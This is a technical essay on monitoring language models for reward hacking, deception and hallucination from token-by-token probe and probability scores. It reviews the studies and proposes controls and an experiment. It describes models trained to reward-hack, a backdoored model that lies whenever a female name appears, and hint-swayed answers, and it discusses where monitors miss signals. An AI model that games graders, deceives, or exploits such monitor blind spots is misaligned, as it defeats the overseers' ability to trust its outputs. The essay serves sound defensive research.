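Reward hacking means getting a high score from a grader without doing the task as intended, for example by stuffing an essay with keywords that the grader counts. It may or may not involve deceiving the grader. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked reward hacking through the reasoning of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*.

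They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. Classifiers on sparse autoencoder features then learned to tell the two versions apart at every token. The researchers tested them on further versions trained on mixtures, with between 5% and 90% reward-hacking examples. To describe how the score p develops, they used two features:

late change = (mean of p over the last 10% of the reasoning) − (mean over the first 10%)

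late slope = slope of a straight line fitted to p over the last 20%

In Llama, the score was high early and then fell, while in Qwen it rose sharply towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when 5% or 10% of the training examples were reward hacks and was more even when the share was larger. Each model's pattern was much the same whether the reasoning was limited to 64 tokens or 512. An alarm triggered by late rises would therefore work on Qwen but not on Llama.

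These curves may not show when the models hack, because the training labels are based on which version wrote each token. Every token from the reward-hacking version counts as hacking, including the harmless ones, so the score measures how easily the classifier can tell the versions apart at each point. The late rise in Qwen could mean that the hacking happens there, or just that the two versions write more differently by then.

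Wilhelm and colleagues use the two features only to describe the series. Their detector averages p over all tokens and the last four layers, and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5. On direct answers from the versions trained only on reward hacks, its F1 score against GPT-4o's judgements was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Falcon and 0.96 for Llama. They don't report whether adding the slope or the change would improve these scores.

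### Uncertainty is a poor substitute

A monitor without access to activations could track how uncertain the model is about each token, as HALT does to detect hallucinations. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) told models to give false answers and found that token uncertainty rose in some models and fell in others, so higher uncertainty was not a consistent sign of lying.

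This is likely because a token's probability measures how predictable the wording is, and a false sentence can be as predictable as a true one. An instruction to lie can make the next word more predictable, or less predictable if many lies are possible. Asad and colleagues also averaged the probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, which could have hidden a brief dip at the lie itself.

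Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true worked better. For lies that the prompt hadn't requested, Qwen3-32B's estimates separated deceptive from other responses with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on two benchmarks. The method failed for a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a female name. That model rated its false answers as likely to be true, and both its stated confidence and its token probabilities were close to useless for detection.

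Asad and colleagues also found that activation probes could detect whether a model recognised a response as deceptive, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. They found no evidence that this recognition was active while the model wrote the response. A follow-up question may therefore produce part of the signal that a probe detects. In that case, a monitor that uses only the original tokens could miss a lie that a follow-up question would reveal, whichever time series features it used.

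### Has anyone tested temporal features on deception?

No published study appears to have computed a full set of temporal features, such as catch22, on answers labelled as deceptive. The test of trajectory features on safe-looking reasoning with harmful answers came close, but many of those cases weren't deceptive, and the features gave no significant gain. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes a classifier that separates honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, but it uses trajectories across layers rather than tokens.

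Merrill and Srivastava ran the nearest test. They tried to predict whether a sentence was a commitment point, using either the model's state at the end of the sentence or the change in that state. One group of features came from the activations, reduced to principal components. Another measured how much the model's attention favoured the current sentence over earlier text. They trained on four of the five situations and tested on the fifth. These are the average AUROCs:

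| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activation | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Change since the previous reading | 0.591 | 0.648 | 0.695 | 0.617 |
| Change from the mean of the previous four | 0.597 | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Current attention | 0.672 | 0.648 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
| Change in attention | 0.674 | 0.638 | 0.720 | 0.715 |

Differences in activations did no better than the current activations, and usually did worse. This is surprising because a commitment point is by definition a sudden change, which should favour differences. Merrill and Srivastava emphasise that changes in attention carry over to new situations, but current attention did about as well on three of the four models. All these AUROCs are too low for a practical alarm.

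The comparison covers only changes over a few readings, not persistence, volatility or the timing of a peak over a whole answer. Its activation features come from the last layer alone. Merrill and Srivastava have released their data, with estimated deception rates for about 1.46 million sentences, so others could test these whole-answer measures against the points where a model's behaviour shifts.

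## What summaries of a series discard, and how to test for it

A whole-answer measure reduces a series of hundreds of scores to one number, so it can fail to detect deception even when the series contains a signal. If it does detect deception, it may be reflecting the length or wording of the answer rather than how the scores change over the answer.

### A summary can't add information

The data processing inequality sets a limit on what any summary can do. Let X be a series, Y the label and t any calculation on the series. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write the inequality as

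I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other on average. In words, a summary can't carry more information about the label than the series it came from. For one model with fixed weights, the text determines the activations, the activations determine the probe's scores and the scores determine the features, so

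I(features; Y) ≤ I(scores; Y) ≤ I(activations; Y) ≤ I(text; Y)

The last step fails if the texts come from models with different weights. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' two models had different hidden goals, and the label depended on which model generated the text.

A summary can still be easier to learn from than the full series. Suppose deceptive answers always score 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 1, 0, honest ones always score 0, 0, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 0, 0, and all four patterns are equally common. The scores determine the label, but logistic regression on them does no better than guessing because both classes average 0.5 at every position. The number of times the score changes is 3 for deceptive answers and 1 for honest ones, so logistic regression on that count classifies every answer correctly.

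Xu and colleagues define usable information to capture this difference. For a family V of permitted classifiers, it is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that a classifier in V can achieve without the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that one can achieve with X. For logistic regression, the four raw scores contain 0 usable bits and the count of changes contains 1 usable bit.

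So time series features can improve a monitor without violating the inequality. But the improvement depends on the baseline classifier, and a more flexible one might have found the same pattern in the raw scores.

### Five pairs that common summaries confuse

The inequality puts no lower limit on how much a summary keeps. In each row of this table, two invented series differ in a way that could matter to a monitor, but some common summaries are the same for both.

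| What differs | First series | Second series | What is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Mean, variance, quantiles |
| Phase | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | Mean, variance, spectrum, autocorrelation |
| Level | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.85, 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 | Every feature of the rescaled series |
| Content off the probe's direction | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 4), (1, 4) | All scores of a probe that reads only the first number |
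| Moment | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0 | Mean, maximum, longest run, autocorrelation |

The first row is the same case as the late-rise and scattered answers compared earlier.

Each wave in a Fourier transform has an amplitude (its size) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts), and the spectrum keeps only the amplitudes. The two series in the second row have the same spectrum because only their phases differ, though one has a spike at the start and the other has a drop at the end. Their autocorrelation is also the same at every lag, but their skewness differs (1.15 and −1.15).

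Discarding the phases can lower accuracy. On a dataset called Beef, Henderson and Fulcher got 72.0% accuracy from 200 raw Fourier amplitudes and phases, while the feature sets that only summarize the spectrum averaged 51.7%. Finer detail about the amplitudes may explain part of that gap. Phases are less useful for text because an event can start at any token.

In the third row, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both series into −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0. Standard catch22 therefore can't distinguish an answer that hovers around 0.1 from one that hovers around 0.9. Adding the mean as a feature solves this, but one argument against doing so is that the mean can shift for irrelevant reasons. *Never a Dull Moment* (Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher, 2023) describes a task of telling two actors apart by the position of a hand on video. The mean and standard deviation alone gave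 100% accuracy because one actor was shorter, but a small change in the camera's angle or distance could ruin the result. A probe's average score can similarly shift when the topic or language changes.

In the fourth row, the activations move in a direction that the probe doesn't measure, so no feature of the scores can recover this information. Recovering it requires a second probe or a measure of how far the activations are from normal ones.

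For the last row, suppose that the first three tokens are the user's prompt and the last three are the model's answer. In the first series the user pastes in a harmful passage, and in the second the model writes one. Computing features separately for prompt and answer, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues do, would distinguish the two series. But often the harmful moment depends on content rather than on the boundary between prompt and answer. For example, an agent may delete a file just before or just after the user approves the deletion, and a score for "deleting a file" could look the same in both cases. The monitor would need another series that records approval, and a feature that records whether approval or deletion came first.

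### A signal that lasts one token

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) found that a model's uncertainty is a very brief signal of hallucination, marking the start of a hallucinated passage but hardly the rest of it. Itkin (2026) cites this finding in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on source documents, in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. For answers by four models, they reproduced the output scores and computed the entropy (the spread of the probabilities) at each token.

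Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 for all four models. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, and the other measures tested did no better. The median hallucinated passage was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model.

A likely reason is that the model chooses among many options when it starts to invent a name or a date, and once it has written the first piece, the rest follows. But true details may begin with an uncertain token too, and Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of hallucinations with all non-hallucinated tokens, most of which don't begin a name or a date. Part of the 0.8 AUROC may therefore have nothing to do with hallucination. The AUROC also varied widely from one answer to the next.

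Averaging would remove most of this signal. Suppose entropy is normally distributed and independent across tokens, with an AUROC of 0.8 for the first token of a seven-token passage and no signal in the other six. The average over the passage would have an AUROC of about 0.62, and the average over a 150-token answer containing it would have about 0.53. Taking the maximum wouldn't help much either, because an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a rise of 1.2 standard deviations, and the highest of 150 ordinary tokens is usually more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

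### Shuffling the scores

A sequence model could do better by detecting the first token and retaining that information. Itkin trained one to label every token in RAGTruth, then tested whether it needed the tokens in order. *HALT* did not include this test. Itkin's detector uses 33 measurements per token instead of activations. These cover the text itself, whether the source supports each sentence, and how improbable each word is under a small separate model.

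| Detector | AUROC per token |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, each token separately | 0.730 |
| Neural network, each token separately | 0.765 |
| Two-way GRU, tokens shuffled | 0.791 |
| Two-way GRU, tokens in order | 0.840 |

For the third row, Itkin shuffled the tokens of every answer before training and testing, keeping each token's measurements and label together. The network could still learn from the general make-up of an answer, so the last 4.9 points come from order. That figure probably understates the value of order, because some of the 33 measurements are running averages, which Itkin computed before shuffling.

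However, a GRU that only read forwards, as a live monitor must, scored 0.802, just 1.1 points above the shuffled network. Token order also helps more on this task than on most, because the labels come in runs. 90.2% of tokens that follow a hallucinated token are hallucinated, compared with 0.6% of those that follow a correct one. A detector that gives one verdict per answer can't use these runs in the same way. Itkin calculates that the dependence between labels fades within about ten tokens, which is close to the window lengths that worked best for the Gemini and Claude probes.

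Applying this test to activations means shuffling the recorded series rather than the text, because a model computes different activations when it reads scrambled text. A detector that still works after shuffling doesn't need the order of the activations. Word order may still have affected each activation, though, because attention copies information from earlier tokens into the activations at later tokens.

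### Randomizing the phases

Shuffling destroys everything that depends on order, from a run of three high scores to a trend over the whole answer. To find out whether anything beyond simple persistence matters, one needs surrogate series that keep the autocorrelation. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, explain how to make them. The method takes the Fourier transform X(k) of a series with N values, replaces the phases with random ones and transforms back:

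x̃(n) = (1/√N) Σ |X(k)| e^(iα(k)) e^(−2πikn/N), summed over k from 0 to N − 1

The angles α(k) are random, but they are chosen in matching pairs so that the surrogate is real-valued, and α(0) is fixed to preserve the mean. The surrogate has the same spectrum as the original, but its values tend towards a bell curve, so if the original has a few high spikes, the surrogate loses them.

A refined version also keeps the original values. It starts from a shuffled copy of the series and alternates between two steps. The first gives the copy the original Fourier amplitudes. The second replaces the copy's highest value with the highest original value, its second highest with the second highest, and so on. The process stops when the order of the values no longer changes. The result has exactly the original values and nearly the original spectrum.

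To test a single series, one chooses a statistic in advance and computes it for the original and for 19 surrogates. If the original is the same kind of series as the surrogates, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, so a highest score for the original is significant at the 5% level. A two-sided test at the same level needs 39 surrogates. The average cubed change from one token to the next is a useful statistic. Linear random processes look the same forwards and backwards, so this average should be near zero for the surrogates.

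Schreiber and Schmitz also show why bursts in a plot are weak evidence that something unusual happened. They generated a series with large bursts by cubing each value of an ordinary autoregressive process with r = 0.9. Surrogates with the same values and spectrum had similar bursts, so nothing special had happened at those moments. A probe's σ function also distorts its scores, which is another reason to analyse logits.

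Probe scores cause two problems for this method. The first is that a Fourier transform treats the series as a loop. If a score ends much higher than it starts, the loop has a jump where the end meets the beginning, and that jump becomes jitter throughout the surrogates. The test may then detect a difference that the method created. In Schreiber and Schmitz's example, the jump accounted for only 0.45% of the series' total power but visibly roughened the surrogate. They fixed it by cutting the series from 1,500 values to 1,350 so that the ends matched. An answer whose deception score rises late would have the same problem, but cutting off its end might remove the deception.

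The second problem is that the test assumes stationarity, but activations change with position even in normal text, so a significant result may reflect only that change. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) mentions an alternative for series with trends, the small-shuffle surrogate, which moves each value only a short distance. This keeps the trend and destroys the local order. To keep most short runs and destroy trends and timing instead, one can cut the series into blocks of, say, 16 tokens and shuffle the blocks.

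When there are several probes, adding the same random angle to every probe's phase at a given frequency preserves the correlations between their scores, while using different angles for each probe destroys them. Comparing a detector's results on the two kinds of randomized series would show whether it uses one score's tendency to rise before another's.

### Simpler explanations to rule out

Length is the easiest alternative explanation to check, by training a classifier on the number of tokens alone, as *HALT* did. Features can also reveal length by accident. According to its documentation, *pycatch22 1.0.2*, the Python version of catch22, substitutes a fixed value when it can't compute a feature. For fluctuation analysis, this happens when a series has fewer than 79 values, so a classifier could learn to recognize answers shorter than 79 tokens. Cutting all answers to the same length prevents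 this, but may also remove the evidence.

The next control is a recalibrated static probe, which fits σ(a·s + b) to the same labels as the temporal detector, where s is the probe's single score. This control is weak by itself because it can correct a reversed ranking if a is negative, but a positive a leaves the order of cases, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A stronger version also takes the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of the scores as inputs.

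The mean and standard deviation alone can be hard to beat. Henderson and colleagues found that a linear classifier using only these two summaries did better than chance on 69 of 128 public time series tasks. They also used the two summaries, computed for 82 brain regions, to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy people in brain scans of 166 people, with a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. Adding the catch22 features lowered it to 63.6%.

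A sequence model's lead over a simpler baseline can shrink when both are tested on a new dataset. On RAGTruth, Itkin's sequence model beat logistic regression by 11 points. When Itkin trained both on RAGTruth and tested them on PsiloQA, a second hallucination dataset, the lead was 1.6 points (0.634 against 0.618). When they were trained on PsiloQA and tested on RAGTruth, it was 5.2 points.

### When the text gives the answer away

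A text-only classifier checks whether the activations contribute anything beyond the wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows how much this control can change a field's results. It compares 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets, four of which had prompts that already contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. Its text-only control measures how similar the words of the two answers are, and it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of those four datasets.

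Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, which uses differences between layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

*PARALLAX* also tests a simple set of time series statistics. A classifier called DRIFT-logp uses the mean, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. These are its AUROCs with Llama-3.3-70B, next to those of the average log-probability alone:

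| Dataset | Text control | Average only | Five statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The five statistics beat the text control only on MedHallu, and on RAGTruth they were close to chance, so the last two columns are weaker evidence for time series features than they appear on their own. Of the five, only the slope clearly depends on the order of the tokens. The minimum tends to fall as answers get longer, and the comparison has no length-only baseline. The five statistics also had a trained classifier to combine them, while the average did not.

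The text control has limits too. It needs both the correct and the hallucinated answer, so no real monitor could use it, and a classifier trained on the answers' text would be a fairer comparison. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table includes 0.39 and 0.78. On HaluBench, the text control is at about chance in one figure but scores 0.77 in the table. The finding about HaluEval doesn't depend on these numbers.

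### Does a monitor need the original computation?

Even a monitor that reads activations may mostly be responding to the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps a monitor to have the activations from the run in which the behaviour happened. Four models answered questions about whether someone had behaved badly, with the user hinting at a preferred answer. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

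The monitors were small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, that switched on only after the conversation had ended. They could use everything the model had stored about the conversation but couldn't change it. Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original activations and three on altered versions of the same conversation, all to predict what happened in the original.

| Input to the monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
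|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Same words, pasted into a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same conversation, after a note that it is a replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations performed best for every model, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. A single number from the original run, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, also did well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96.

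The differences were larger in cases where rewording the question changed whether the hint had an effect. Every monitor did worse on these cases. The AUROC of the log-probability difference was up to 0.275 lower than in the other cases, and the monitor with the original activations did best for all four models. So the original run contains extra information, mostly in these wording-sensitive cases.

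A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a monitor has found a trace of the decision, because the monitor keeps most of its performance when the same model reads the same words in another setting. But the altered versions still use that model's activations, so the results don't show that a text-only classifier would do as well. The models also gave one-token answers without reasoning, so there was no long series to analyse, but the same method would work for time series features. If a late rise in a deception score appears just as clearly when the model reads the answer as a pasted transcript, the rise probably reflects the text.

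### One complete experiment

These controls fit into a single test of whether the shape of a deception probe's scores helps to detect deceptive answers.

1. Collect about 10,000 answers from at least four sources, with honest and deceptive answers to the same tasks. Train on all but one source, test on the one left out, and repeat for each source.
2. Take a probe trained on other data and record its logit at every token of every answer.
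3. Train classifiers on the same labels with four different inputs: the length, the static score, the mean with the standard deviation and quantiles, and all of these plus catch22. Also fine-tune a language model to classify the text alone.
4. Make 19 copies of the whole dataset with shuffled scores, 19 with shuffled 16-token blocks and 19 with refined phase-randomized scores. Recompute the features and retrain the largest classifier on each copy.
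5. Set every threshold to flag 1% of honest answers from the training sources. On the source left out, report recall and the actual false positive rate.

The number of deceptive test answers matters most. Suppose the order-free summaries catch 43% of deceptive answers and catch22 raises this to 48%, by catching another 10% of the answers and missing 5% that were caught before. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level, the test needs about 470 deceptive answers. *AgentDecept*'s test had 37. A 1% false-alarm rate gives only ten false alarms per thousand honest answers, so the test also needs a few thousand of those.

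| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Length alone does as well as the full classifier | The features mostly measure length |
| The recalibrated static score does as well | Earlier gains came from better labels or a corrected ranking |
| The mean, standard deviation and quantiles do as well | Level and spread are enough |
| Fully shuffled scores do as well as the real ones | Order adds nothing that these features can measure |
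| Full shuffling lowers recall but block shuffling doesn't | Short runs carry the signal, so a rolling average may be enough |
| Phase-randomized scores do as well | Persistence is enough, and direction and timing add nothing |
| The text classifier does as well | The activations add no detection, but the probe may save computation |
| The gain disappears on the source left out | The features learned a quirk of the training data |

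If the real scores beat those from all 57 copies and every simpler classifier, including on new sources, that would be good evidence that trends, direction or timing help. The full shuffle should be chosen in advance as the main test, because trying three kinds of surrogate makes a false positive more likely. The copies need no further runs of the language model, and computing catch22 for all of them would take about an hour and a half at ten milliseconds per series.
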